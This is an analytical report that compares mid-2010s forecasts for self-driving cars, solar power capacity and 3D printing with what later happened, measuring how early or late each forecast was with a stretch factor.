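### How late each forecast was

The table below gives the stretch factor for each milestone, or a minimum where the event has not happened.

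| Forecaster | Milestone | Made | Due | Outcome | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | Level 3 car on sale | 2017 | 2020 | March 2021 | About 1.1 |
| Zimmer | Fully autonomous rides in a big city | 2016 | 2021 or 2022 | 2024, from Waymo in San Francisco | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Zimmer | Most Lyft rides autonomous | 2016 | 2021 | Not yet | At least 2.0 |
| Zimmer | Private car ownership nearly over in big US cities | 2016 | 2025 | Not yet | At least 1.1 |
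| Ford | High-volume level 4 car in a ride service | 2016 | 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 | At least 2.0 |
| BMW Group | Fully automated driving in series production | 2016 | 2021 | Not yet | At least 2.0 |
| Musk | Complete autonomy in a Tesla | 2015 | 2017 | Not by mid-2026 | More than 5 |
| McKinsey | Up to 15% of new cars sold | 2016 | 2030 | Not yet due | None yet |

The result in Zimmer's second row depends heavily on the milestone. If the milestone is fully autonomous rides in a big city, San Francisco got them in 2024, a stretch factor of 1.6 for a forecast date of 2021. If a suburb counts, Waymo's Phoenix service arrived in 2020, a year early (a stretch factor of 0.8). Neither was a Lyft service, so both figures measure how well Zimmer understood the technology rather than whether Lyft kept its promise.

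Zimmer's forecast about car ownership was probably the worst in the table, even though it has the lowest minimum of any unfulfilled forecast. That minimum is low only because the forecast's date passed just a year ago. Most American households still own cars, and a few thousand taxis can't replace them. Even if Zimmer was right about the direction of the change in ownership, he was far off about its size.

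The method used earlier for growing quantities can also estimate how long it would take to reach the million robotaxis Musk forecast. Brooks cites estimates that add up to about 1,800 Waymo cars in August 2025, so the fleet roughly doubled in a year. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach a million in about eight years, around 2034. At 50% a year, the rate at which rides in California grew, it would take nearly 14 years. Using Waymo's fleet is generous to Musk, who was forecasting Tesla's.

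McKinsey's "up to 15%" is almost impossible to score because it is an upper limit and applies only once technical and regulatory problems are resolved. Even a share of 0.1% in 2030 would not strictly contradict it. People who planned around the figure probably read it as a plausible high estimate. The world buys more than 80 million new cars a year, so 15% would be more than 12 million in 2030, over 3,000 times the size of Waymo's fleet in September 2026. In 2024, Goldman Sachs expected level 4 cars to make up only about 2.5% of sales in 2030.

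### Brooks's forecasts and the opposite error

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own dated forecasts, which he says many readers found very pessimistic. One was that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. By the end of 2024 anyone in San Francisco could order such a ride on Waymo's app. Brooks conceded that the service "looks and feels like" the one he had described, eight years earlier than he had predicted. Because 2032 was the earliest date he thought possible, the stretch factor is at most 6/14, or 0.43.

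Most of Brooks's other forecasts about cars held up, partly because of how he framed them. The self-driving section of his table has 18 forecasts, including some about electric and flying cars. Seventeen of them give only an earliest date or rule the event out before 2050, so they stay correct if the event is late or never happens. In the only forecast with a latest date, Brooks expected a major city to close a substantial area to human drivers between 2027 and 2031. He now says that the later date is in grave danger, because almost no city has considered the idea. Although he underestimated the taxis, he was too optimistic about cities rearranging their streets for them.

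Brooks also forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In July 2026 he marked this forecast as correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached 14 by September. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about 39, so the forecast will probably hold, but by a smaller margin than Brooks assumed.

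### Does a car with remote helpers count as driverless?

Brooks does not accept that Waymo has proved his 2032 forecast wrong. He argues that in 2018 everyone understood "self driving" to mean that a car would go where its passenger told it with no further human input. Waymo relies on what he calls "three separate crews of humans". Customer agents answer calls from passengers. Remote staff look through the car's cameras and give it instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a job, through an app called Honk, to close doors that passengers have left open.

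A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars depend on remote staff. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended its service in the area.

Brooks's critics think he is changing the test. In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion thread on the forum Hacker News, one commenter accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported only about one disengagement per 10,000 miles in California in 2024. That figure doesn't settle the matter, because it measures how often a test driver or the system switched off automated driving, not how often a remote worker answered a question.

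According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. Brooks had written that people believed the cars got help every few miles. The state's count may miss help that does not require a stop, but it suggests that the great majority of rides finish without remote assistance.

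Brooks has since softened his position, though not consistently. In *House Cleaning* he agreed to count taxis with remote helpers toward his 50-city forecast, as long as nobody from the company sits in a front seat. But if such a service counts in 50 cities, it should also count in one, and then the 2032 forecast failed in 2024. His better argument is that the forecast specified arbitrary locations, which Waymo does not quite offer, since it still chooses exactly where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

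Brooks's 2032 forecast looks like a miss. Its 2018 wording did not mention remote staff, and his note beside it described the milestone as the service Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already provided. A passenger who travels across San Francisco with no driver in the car has nearly that service.

A fair comparison uses the same definition for Brooks and the executives. Under the strict definition, nobody has yet built a driverless taxi service, so Brooks was right and all the executives' taxi forecasts whose dates have passed were wrong. Under the looser one, Brooks's forecast was at least eight years too late, and the executives who promised driverless taxis in a big city around 2020 or 2021 were a few years too early. Even under the looser definition, the promises of privately owned self-driving cars and huge fleets failed.

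### Why the cars were late

Ordinary driving was easier for engineers to prepare the cars for than the many situations that are each rare but together common. Brooks describes an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a long load hanging off the back on his steep street. He had to stand in its way. He says a human driver would have turned around. McKinsey had warned in a 2017 report that cars would need exposure to many uncommon situations before anyone could trust them.

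Proving that a car is safe takes even more driving than making it safe. Road accidents in the United States kill about one person for every 80 million miles that people drive. If a self-driving car were exactly that dangerous, the chance that it would cover *n* miles without a death would be

$$P = e^{-n/80{,}000{,}000}$$

That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 240 million miles, so a company would need to drive that far without a death to be reasonably confident that its car was at least as safe as human drivers. When Ford announced its 2021 car, it was expanding its test fleet to about 30 and planned to triple it the next year. Ninety cars each driving 100,000 miles a year would take about 27 years to cover that distance. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate would take less than two years.

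Companies can learn faster from minor crashes, which are far more common. Waymo reported 201 collisions of any kind in California that quarter, or six per million miles. But a single serious accident can undo years of progress. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about its safety problems. GM suspended the service late that year and shut it down in December 2024.

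Money was another reason. In October 2022 Ford stopped backing Argo AI, the start-up developing its driverless technology, and wrote off $2.7 billion. *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown* (Wessling, 2022) quotes Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, as saying that the industry had invested more than $100 billion without anyone defining "a profitable business model at scale". Farley also said that reliable sensors were not yet cheap, and that cars needed better software to drive more safely than people in complicated cities. Argo's taxis had been carrying Lyft passengers in Austin and Miami, so Lyft also lost one of its ways of meeting Zimmer's forecast.

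A driverless taxi also saves less on labour than its name suggests, because people still have to clean it, plug it in, assist it remotely and fetch it when it breaks down. Remote help in California stayed at about 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, so the workload grew with the distance driven. In the third quarter, 47.9% of those miles had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. The high share of empty miles may be temporary, since Waymo was adding cars ahead of demand and preparing to enter new areas.

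A taxi company has to expand city by city, because each city requires permission, local depots and local staff, and has its own weather and traffic. In August 2026 California's regulator allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, but Waymo said it would do so gradually. Of its 14 cities, only Denver regularly gets much snow. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that forecasters go badly wrong when they confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. Zimmer's forecasts fit this description. He predicted that the first fully autonomous rides would come in 2021 or 2022 and that autonomous cars would provide a majority of all Lyft rides by 2021, which left no time to build a fleet.

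### Why taxis came before private cars

Many early forecasts described a family car that could drive its owner to work. Musk added that owners could rent their cars to strangers when they weren't using them. Zimmer disagreed in 2016, arguing that few owners would want to do this and that passengers would expect clean, well-maintained cars, which a company could provide more reliably. He was right that the technology would first take the form of company-run fleets, though his dates were wrong and Waymo, not Lyft, built the leading fleet.

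The limits of level 4 technology also favour taxis over private cars. Someone who pays for a private car expects it to work on a trip to another state, but a taxi company can refuse rides outside the area it has tested. It can also spread the cost of expensive sensors over many passengers. On the September figures, each Waymo car in California gave up to 24 rides a day, whereas a private car spends most of the day parked. A private owner would also need some equivalent of Waymo's remote staff, and would have to spread that cost over a few trips a day.

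## How did the solar power forecasts of the mid-2010s turn out?

Most of the self-driving car forecasts gave dates that were too early, but solar power grew several times faster than the best-known energy forecasters of the mid-2010s expected. The clearest underestimate came from the International Energy Agency, whose yearly *World Energy Outlook* many governments use for planning.

Solar forecasts usually give capacity, the most power that all the world's panels could produce at once in full sun. It is measured in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Panels produce far less than their capacity on average, because of night and cloud, but capacity is a fair measure of how many panels people have installed.

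### What the agency projected

The central scenario of the IEA's 2014 outlook had solar reaching 930 GW in 2040, according to PV Tech's *Solar and wind to help renewables to world energy top slot*. The projections in the next two editions were higher. The figures below come from the annexes of those editions, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2015* (2015) and IEA (2016). The central scenario assumes that governments carry out the policies they have adopted, and makes a cautious allowance for those they have announced. The climate scenario assumes policies strong enough to limit warming to about 2°C. A dash marks a year that the annexes leave out.

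| Outlook and scenario | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 | Average added per year, 2020–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, central | 397 GW | 560 GW | 728 GW | 1,066 GW | 33 GW |
| 2015, climate | 420 GW | – | 938 GW | 1,519 GW | 55 GW |
| 2016, central | 481 GW | 715 GW | 949 GW | 1,405 GW | 46 GW |
| 2016, climate | 517 GW | – | 1,278 GW | 2,108 GW | 80 GW |

The central scenarios have almost no growth in yearly additions. The world installed about 40 GW of solar in 2013 and again in 2014. The 2015 edition has 37 GW a year until 2020, then 33 or 34 GW a year until 2040. The 2016 edition starts from a higher level, about 51 GW a year, and then stays between 44 and 47. These are net figures, after subtracting worn-out panels, but that makes little difference before the 2030s. The Energy Watch Group's *IEA creates misleading future scenarios for solar power generation* allowed for replacements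 and still found that the additions in the 2015 edition stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035. (The group campaigns for renewable energy, but its arithmetic agrees with the agency's own tables.)

Solar grew much faster than forecast. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that the world added more than 600 GW of solar in 2025, about 12% more than in 2024, which brought the total to around 2,800 GW. Solar now has more installed capacity than any other electricity source. The 2025 additions alone exceeded the 560 GW that the IEA had projected in 2015 for the world's total solar capacity in 2025. China accounted for the largest part of the difference. The IEA had projected that China would add about 245 GW over the whole period to 2040, but it added nearly 370 GW in 2025 alone.

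### Right about growth, wrong about additions

The agency correctly projected that total solar capacity would rise, but its 2015 figure for 2025 was too low by a factor of five and its 2016 figure by a factor of four. The direction was nearly impossible to get wrong. Panels last 25 to 30 years and most of them were new, so total capacity would have kept rising even if sales had collapsed.

Yearly additions are the harder test, and the IEA got their direction wrong. Its 2015 edition forecast that they would slip from 40 GW to about 33 GW and stay there, but they rose fifteenfold. The error is clearest in the regional claims. The IEA wrote that the European Union and the United States appeared to "have already reached a peak in annual capacity additions". The European Union had added 57 GW in the four years after 2010, and it added almost 70 GW in 2025 alone.

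Both verdicts describe the same projection, so the claim that forecasters get the direction right and the date wrong depends on which quantity the scorer picks. Investors deciding whether to build a panel factory needed to know yearly additions, and the projection would have misled them about the direction.

### How early was the world?

The 2015 projection stops at 1,066 GW in 2040, so finding the year in which it reaches today's 2,800 GW means extending it. Between 2035 and 2040 it adds 166 GW, or 33.2 GW a year. At that rate the missing 1,734 GW would take another 52 years, which puts the date at about 2092. The world got there at the end of 2025, so the stretch factor is

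$$\frac{2025 - 2015}{2092 - 2015} = \frac{10}{77} \approx 0.13$$

The world needed about an eighth of the projected time, but that comparison is harsh because the agency published no projections beyond 2040. A fairer one stays within the years it covered. Subtracting the 2024 and 2025 additions from the total leaves roughly 1,650 GW at the end of 2023, so capacity had reached the level projected for 2040 by then at the latest. The stretch factor is therefore at most 8/25, or 0.32, and for the 2016 edition at most 7/24, or 0.29.

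Shorter horizons give similar results. According to the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, capacity grew tenfold between 2010 and 2017, from 39 GW to about 390 GW. The 397 GW projected for 2020 was therefore reached around the beginning of 2018, in a little over two years instead of five, which gives a stretch factor of about 0.4. The 2010 edition projected 180 GW for 2024, but a study described in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* (2015) found that this capacity was already in place by January 2015. The stretch factor there is 5/14, or 0.36.

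The agency's error was large but consistent. From 2010 onwards, cutting its forecast waiting times to about a third would have made them much more accurate.

### What others forecast in 2015

Bloomberg New Energy Finance, a research firm that sells energy forecasts to investors, did better. Its *New Energy Outlook* (2015) projected 3,429 GW of new solar by 2040. Added to the 176 GW installed by the end of 2014, that makes about 3,600 GW, more than three times the agency's central figure. The forecast still put this growth too late. It would reach 2,800 GW in 2034 if the additions came evenly, at about 132 GW a year, or in 2038 if capacity grew by the same percentage every year. These dates give a stretch factor between 0.4 and 0.5.

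Greenpeace published a scenario with the wind and solar trade associations. According to pv magazine, its yearly additions grow until about 2040 and then decline because the world runs entirely on renewable energy by then. Greenpeace was describing a goal and how to reach it, and the trade associations had a commercial interest in selling panels and turbines. Even so, the scenario's steadily growing market looks much more like what followed than the agency's flat one does.

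The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) was more pessimistic than the IEA. Its *International Energy Outlook 2016* projected 225 GW of solar in 2040 for all the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The IEA projected 518 GW for the same countries that year. For the developing countries of Asia, including China, the EIA projected 215 GW in 2035, well below what China alone installed in 2025.

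### Why the projections came out flat

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, charted the solar projections from every edition of the IEA's forecasts against the actual figures. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes his finding that since 2002 the agency had "every single time" assumed that the sector would hardly grow or would even contract. On the chart, the line for the actual figures climbs steeply, and each year's projection branches off it sideways. The agency kept raising its starting point to match the latest figures but never changed the slope of its projections.

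One reason is that it treated government support as the main driver of solar. On that view, if subsidies lead to 40 GW of additions a year, keeping them the same keeps additions at 40 GW. Jonathan Koomey, another energy researcher, objects in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that additions had been growing fast under existing policies, so keeping those policies should have kept the growth going.

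Koomey also points to an inconsistency over cost in the 2015 projection. Solar panels have become 20% to 25% cheaper with each doubling of the total number ever produced. The projection has capacity growing sixfold from its 2014 level, which is about 2.6 doublings, so panels should end up costing roughly half as much. Yet annual sales do not rise in the projection, which is strange if the price halves.

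The agency's cost assumptions may have made this worse. Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* (2016), whose writer had studied the agency's computer model for a master's thesis, found that the costs assumed in the 2014 outlook were higher than the prices people paid in the following years. This made solar uncompetitive in the model, so only subsidised panels were added. With few new panels, there was little learning to bring costs down, and the high costs in turn limited new panels. The agency had not published its later cost assumptions, so outsiders could not check how far this also explains the 2015 and 2016 figures.

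The IEA defended its projection of flat additions in its note on exponential growth, written after several more years of record solar installations. It calculated that the market had grown by 27% a year for five years. At that rate, additions would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times all the power capacity that the world built in 2015. The combined ambitions of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year. The agency also argued that cheap panels would not guarantee sales, because each new panel adds power at midday, when there is already plenty, and so earns less as solar's share rises. It warned that the market might stagnate or decline without stronger policies.

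The rejected curve did well. Starting from the 97 GW installed in 2017, growth of 27% a year gives

$$97 \times 1.27^{8} \approx 656 \text{ GW in } 2025$$

against an actual figure of just over 600 GW. The five big markets' 70 GW a year is less than a fifth of what China installed in 2025.

The agency could point to one brief pause in its favour. According to the IEA's *Renewable capacity growth worldwide stalled in 2018* (2019), renewable power as a whole added no more capacity in 2018 than in 2017, after nearly two decades of growth.

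### "Scenarios, not forecasts"

The IEA's main reply to critics is that it was not making a forecast. It states in the 2015 outlook that the results of the central scenario "do not constitute a forecast", because governments will certainly adopt new policies. In the foreword, executive director Fatih Birol writes that the outlook exists to prompt changes in policy, and that success does not mean matching the projections. When a journalist asked him in November 2015 about the low solar numbers, Birol answered that they followed government support and would rise if support rose. According to pv magazine, he added that the solar numbers in the climate scenario were "on the dot".

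Part of the error came from governments strengthening their policies, since a scenario based on the policies of mid-2015 could not include all the later changes. China, for example, set a 2020 solar target of 1.8 GW in 2008 and had raised it to 105 GW by the end of 2016.

In the 2015 edition, the climate scenario Birol mentioned has solar capacity reaching 1,519 GW in 2040, a level the world passed by the end of 2023. The rest of the scenario did not come true. It has carbon dioxide emissions from energy falling to about 31 billion tonnes in 2020, but in 2018 they were at a record 33 billion. Solar grew much faster than in the scenario even though climate policy as a whole was weaker than it assumed. A later review of the agency's outlooks since 1993, summarised in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development*, found that even the most ambitious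 scenarios vastly underestimated solar.

The agency also compares poorly with Bloomberg New Energy Finance, which forecast three times as much solar even though it made the harsher assumption that solar would get no further policy support from 2018. Bloomberg's model added solar wherever it became the cheapest option. Its forecast still had solar growing too late, partly because it also underestimated how fast costs would fall. It expected solar projects to become 48% cheaper by 2040, but costs had already fallen by two-thirds by about 2018.

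The agency also publishes real forecasts, in separate market reports that look about five years ahead, and those were too low as well. Carbon Brief's *IEA* (2017) reports that the 2017 edition forecast 740 GW of solar by 2022, after the agency had raised its forecast by more than a third in a single year. Even if the world had added as much solar in 2023 as it did in 2024, the total at the end of 2022 would have been about 1,100 GW, so the forecast was at least a third too low. The trade publication PV Tech wrote in *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) that these forecasts should carry a warning.

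The agency is right that a conditional scenario is not a forecast, but that distinction doesn't explain the error, because its forecasts and its climate scenario erred in the same direction. The most likely cause is the assumptions all of these publications shared about costs and how buyers respond when costs fall.

### The price of solar modules

A forecast of price alone turned out better. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond applied their random-walk cost model to solar modules, the factory-made panels used in solar plants. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Continuing that trend gives about $0.14 in 2030, before inflation. Farmer and Lafond also gave a range of outcomes around the trend, with a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

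Prices fell faster than the trend of 10% a year. The IEA reported that solar costs had dropped by about two-thirds in the five years to about 2018. At the trend rate, they would have dropped by 41% in that time and taken more than ten years to fall by two-thirds, so the stretch factor is about 0.5. The IEA's figure covers solar power generally, and modules had been getting cheaper faster than the other parts of a solar plant, so module prices were probably even further ahead of the trend. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for roughly 10 cents a watt, less than the trend gives for 2030, although a glut of factories had pushed prices unusually low.

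This forecast still put the price drop too late, but the agency's forecasts were far worse, and Farmer and Lafond said how wrong theirs might be. One outcome can't show whether 5% was the right probability, but it does fit the direction they forecast, since nearly all of their range lay below the 2013 price.

### The flat line returns

The International Energy Agency changed its view for a while. Its 2020 outlook projected record solar additions in every year from 2022 to 2040, even in the scenario that counts only existing policies, according to PV Tech's *IEA*. Additions did set a record each year up to 2025.

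The IEA's 2025 publications again projected a plateau. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expected nearly 600 GW in 2025, slightly less in each year from 2026 to 2028, just over 600 GW in 2029 and close to 700 GW in 2030. Because this is a forecast, the agency cannot defend it by saying that its scenarios are not forecasts. For the two main scenarios in that year's *World Energy Outlook*, TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* (2025) gives about 540 GW a year in one, roughly the 2024 level, and about 650 GW a year by 2035 in the other.

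A plateau is more believable now than it was in 2015. If additions kept growing at 27% a year, the world would install about 2,000 GW in 2030, more than two-thirds of the total capacity at the end of 2025. Growth has to slow eventually, and there are signs it could be soon. China replaced its fixed solar tariffs with competitive auctions in June 2025, and its installations slowed in the second half of that year. American solar additions fell in 2025. In a growing number of countries, grid operators have to switch off solar plants at sunny hours, or electricity prices drop below zero. The agency's forecast is also not the lowest this time. It implies about 5,800 GW in total at the end of 2030, while the consulting firm GlobalData expected 4,800 GW.

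However, the agency's reasons are again mostly about policy in China and the United States, and the 2025 total has already exceeded the 540 GW in its lower scenario. A forecaster who predicts a plateau every year also deserves little credit when one finally comes, because repeating the prediction guarantees being right eventually.

The agency's current forecast will have been right if annual additions stay below about 650 GW in 2026, 2027 and 2028, and total capacity in 2030 is near 5,800 GW. One year of flat additions would be weak evidence for it, as 2018 showed. Additions in 2027 would be a sharper test, because they will reach the 700 GW the agency expects in 2030 if the world again needs only about a third of the time the agency allows.

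## How did the 3D printing forecasts of the mid-2010s turn out?

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, by melting plastic, hardening liquid resin with light or fusing metal powder with a laser. Engineers had used such machines since the 1980s, mostly to make prototypes. Around 2013, forecasters began to expect much wider use. Some popular accounts predicted a small factory in every home and printers replacing much of mass production.

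### What forecasters expected

The research firm Gartner forecast worldwide 3D printer shipments every autumn. Gartner (2014) expected them to more than double each year and reach 2.3 million in 2018. Gartner (2015) expected 5.6 million in 2019, and Gartner (2016) expected 6.7 million in 2020. By Gartner's count, manufacturers shipped only 219,168 in 2015.

In *Wohlers Report 2013* (2013), the consulting firm Wohlers Associates forecast that industry-wide 3D printing revenue, including printers, materials, software and parts that companies print for customers, would reach $10.8 billion by 2021. A year later the firm roughly doubled that figure and expected the industry to reach it a year sooner. It now forecast $12.8 billion by 2018 and more than $21 billion by 2020, according to Laser Focus World's *3D printing, additive manufacturing poised to grow 4X in 2018* (2014). This required growth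 of about 32% a year for seven years, although the industry had averaged 25.4% over the previous 25 years. In a talk reported by MCADCafe (2015), the firm's founder, Terry Wohlers, still expected about $21 billion in five years.

Other forecasts varied widely. Stock analysts' forecasts for 2020 ranged from $7 billion to $21.3 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Roundup Of 3D Printing Market Forecasts And Estimates, 2014* (2014). Frost & Sullivan's *Future of 3-D Printing* (2014) forecast a market of $21.5 billion in 2025. The research firm IDTechEx expected only $4 billion in 2025 for equipment, materials and software, according to Electronic Specifier's *3D printing market to grow to $4bn (USD) by 2025*.

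The largest estimate came from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, which in 2013 forecast an economic impact of $230 billion to $550 billion a year by 2025. Economic impact includes what buyers save as well as what they spend. The institute expected the largest share, $100 billion to $300 billion, to come from consumers. McKinsey's *Additive manufacturing* gives a lower range of $100 billion to $250 billion, if adoption continued at its current rate. A 2015 World Economic Forum survey of technology executives also included three 3D printing milestones.

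### When the totals arrived

Nobody publishes one consistent series of printer shipments, but two calculations for 2024 both give about 4.1 million consumer printers. The first uses the industry overview, HKEX's *行業概覽*, from the prospectus of Creality, a Chinese printer maker that applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. The overview puts the average price of a consumer printer at $500 and the market leader's printer sales at about $730 million, or 35.5% of the total. The second uses Creality's own shipments, which were around 700,000 according to 3D Printing Journal's *Creality goes public* and 16.9% of the total according to Manufactur3D's *Creality is going public*.

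Shipments of printers under $2,500 rose 26% in 2025, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026), which would bring the total to about 5.2 million. China exported 5.03 million printers that year, not counting those sold within China, according to customs data in *China's 5 Million-Printer Export Year Signals Desktop AM at Scale*. It exported 6.81 million in the first ten months of 2026, according to the state broadcaster 央视网's *85.9%、681万台，出口量质齐升！3D打印产业“加速跑”开辟应用新空间* (2026). Annual shipments worldwide therefore reached 5.6 million, Gartner's forecast for 2019, in 2025 or 2026.

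It is less certain when annual shipments reached Gartner's earlier figure of 2.3 million. Manufactur3D reports that Creality's 4.4 million printers made up 27.9% of all consumer shipments from 2020 to 2024, which implies a total of 15.8 million. Shipments averaged 2.9 million a year from 2020 to 2023, so they must have passed 2.3 million by 2023.

The fairest test of a Wohlers forecast of industry revenue is the firm's own later count, which was about $11.9 billion for 2019 and $12.8 billion for 2020. Wohlers Associates' *Wohlers Report 2025 shows 9.1% AM industry growth* gives $21.9 billion for 2024, and ASTM (2026), the standards body that now produces the report, gives $24.2 billion for 2025.

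| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Reached | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 2014 | 2.3 million printers a year in 2018 | Probably 2020 to 2023 | 1.5 to 2.25 |
| Gartner | 2015 | 5.6 million printers a year in 2019 | 2025 or 2026 | 2.5 or 2.75 |
| Gartner | 2016 | 6.7 million printers a year in 2020 | 2026 | 2.5 |
| Wohlers Associates | 2013 | $10.8 billion in 2021 | 2019 | 0.75 |
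| Wohlers Associates | 2014 | $12.8 billion in 2018 | 2020 | 1.5 |
| Wohlers Associates | 2014 | $21 billion in 2020 | 2024 | 1.7 |
| Frost & Sullivan | 2014 | $21.5 billion in 2025 | 2024 | 0.9 |
| McKinsey Global Institute | 2013 | Impact of $230 billion to $550 billion in 2025 | Not yet | At least 1.1 |

Gartner forecast in 2015 that shipments would grow 23-fold in four years. They grew about that much, but it took ten or eleven years. The two Wohlers forecasts missed in opposite directions, and the 2013 one, made before the excitement peaked, was more accurate. Equipment, materials and software brought in about $12.6 billion of the 2025 total, three times what IDTechEx had forecast.

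The revenue dates depend on which estimate is used. *3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again*, from the firm Additive Manufacturing Research, gives an estimate a third lower than the Wohlers figure, and by that estimate revenue still has not reached $21 billion. ASTM also changed how the Wohlers figures are compiled when it took over the report, so the 2024 total may not be strictly comparable with the $3.07 billion for 2013.

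### The home printer's slump and return

MakerBot, a New York company, made the best-known home 3D printer of the early 2010s. Stratasys, a larger printer maker, bought the company in 2013 for about $400 million in shares. In 2015 MakerBot laid off about a fifth of its staff and closed its shops, and in 2016 it stopped making printers in Brooklyn. Its machines had a reputation for clogging, and owners had to find or design objects worth printing.

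Growth had started to slow before the sale. Sales of personal printers grew by an average of 346% a year from 2008 to 2011 but only 46% in 2012, according to the *Wohlers Report 2013*. In the first nine months of 2016, manufacturers shipped 217,073 printers of all kinds, according to CONTEXT's *Global Desktop 3D Printer Market Rises +27% in 2016*. Desktop shipments rose 27%, when Gartner had expected the whole market to double. Unit sales kept growing through the slump, even as expectations and the early leaders collapsed. IT-Online's *Desktop 3D printers lead sector growth* (2017) reported a CONTEXT analyst's view that the idea of "a 3D printer for every household" no longer drove sales by itself. XYZprinting, a Taiwanese company that had led the market for cheap printers, turned to industrial machines in 2019, according to *2019 Year in Review*.

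Cheap kits started the recovery. Creality shipped more than a million printers in 2020, nearly all of them kits that buyers assemble themselves, and ChannelWise reports that kit sales almost doubled that year. In May 2022 the Shenzhen company Bambu Lab released the X1, a fast multicolour printer. Bambu Lab shipped 1.2 million printers in 2024 and had 37% of the market for cheap printers in 2025.

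Price explains only part of this. In *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026), the Chinese financial news service 财联社 credits entry-level machines at around 1,000 yuan (about $140), software that handles the set-up, and libraries of ready-made designs. But the average price of a consumer printer rose from $350 in 2020 to $500 in 2024, according to Creality's prospectus. Cheap printers became good, but many buyers still paid extra for better ones. The design libraries matter because most owners can't model an object themselves. Bambu Lab's library had about 10 million monthly users in 2025, according to *Bambu Lab Says 2025 Was a Breakout Year*.

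Gartner had been sceptical about households, and its 2015 forecast named schools and universities as the main buyers of cheap printers. The forecast was too optimistic about the total and probably too pessimistic about homes. Not every consumer printer goes to a home, though. 财联社 reports that Chinese "print farms", workshops with rows of consumer printers, run about 300,000 of them.

Consumer 3D printers have sold in large numbers for a hobby machine, but far fewer than one for each home. Even if every consumer printer shipped from 2020 to 2026 were in a home and still working, there would be about 29 million, or fewer than one for every 70 households in the world. The United States imported almost 2 million printers from China in 2025, or about one for every 70 American households.

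### The parts that moved to printing

While the public argued about home printers, some manufacturers had already switched to 3D printing. Makers of custom hearing aids began printing the shells around 2000 and by the mid-2010s printed nearly all of them. Each shell has to fit one person's ear canal, so the printer works from a scan of an impression of the ear. Clear plastic dental aligners, which straighten teeth in small steps, need a different shape for every patient and every step. Align Technology, which makes Invisalign, produces about a million aligners a day by printing a model of the teeth for each one and forming a plastic sheet over it.

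Aircraft makers print parts for other reasons. The fuel nozzle tip in GE's LEAP jet engine used to be welded together from about 20 pieces. GE now prints it as a single piece that weighs about 25% less, and had made 100,000 of them by 2021. 央视网 describes an engine cooling part with many fine holes that used to be made from several moulded sections. Printing cut the time needed to make it from more than a month to a day.

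These successes are narrow. According to MCADCafe, Airbus planned in 2015 to print 30 tons of metal parts a month by 2018. That would be about 360 tons a year, less than 1% of the weight of the aircraft Airbus delivers annually.

IDTechEx had named most of these uses. It expected medical and dental products, jewellery and aerospace to lead the growth, but its total was wrong by a factor of three. Hearing aids and aligners were already well-known uses in 2013, so forecasters could have asked which other products had the same features.

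### Why moulds win at volume

Most plastic goods come from injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a metal mould. The mould is expensive and each part after that is cheap. A printer needs no mould, but every part costs about the same as the last. The number of parts at which the two methods cost the same is

$$n = \frac{\text{cost of the mould}}{\text{cost of a printed part} - \text{cost of a moulded part}}$$

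Suppose a mould costs $10,000, each moulded part costs another $0.50 and each printed part costs $5.50. These are round numbers for a small, simple object.

| Parts made | Cost of each, moulded | Cost of each, printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000.50 | $5.50 |
| 100 | $100.50 | $5.50 |
| 2,000 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 100,000 | $0.60 | $5.50 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.51 | $5.50 |

Printing is cheaper than moulding below 2,000 parts. If the cost of printing halves, the break-even point rises only to about 4,400. To match moulding at a million parts, a printed part would have to cost 51 cents. This is why better and cheaper printers made printing competitive for more small jobs but not for large ones. It also explains why printing works for aligners, since each has a different shape and is a batch of one even when a million are made.

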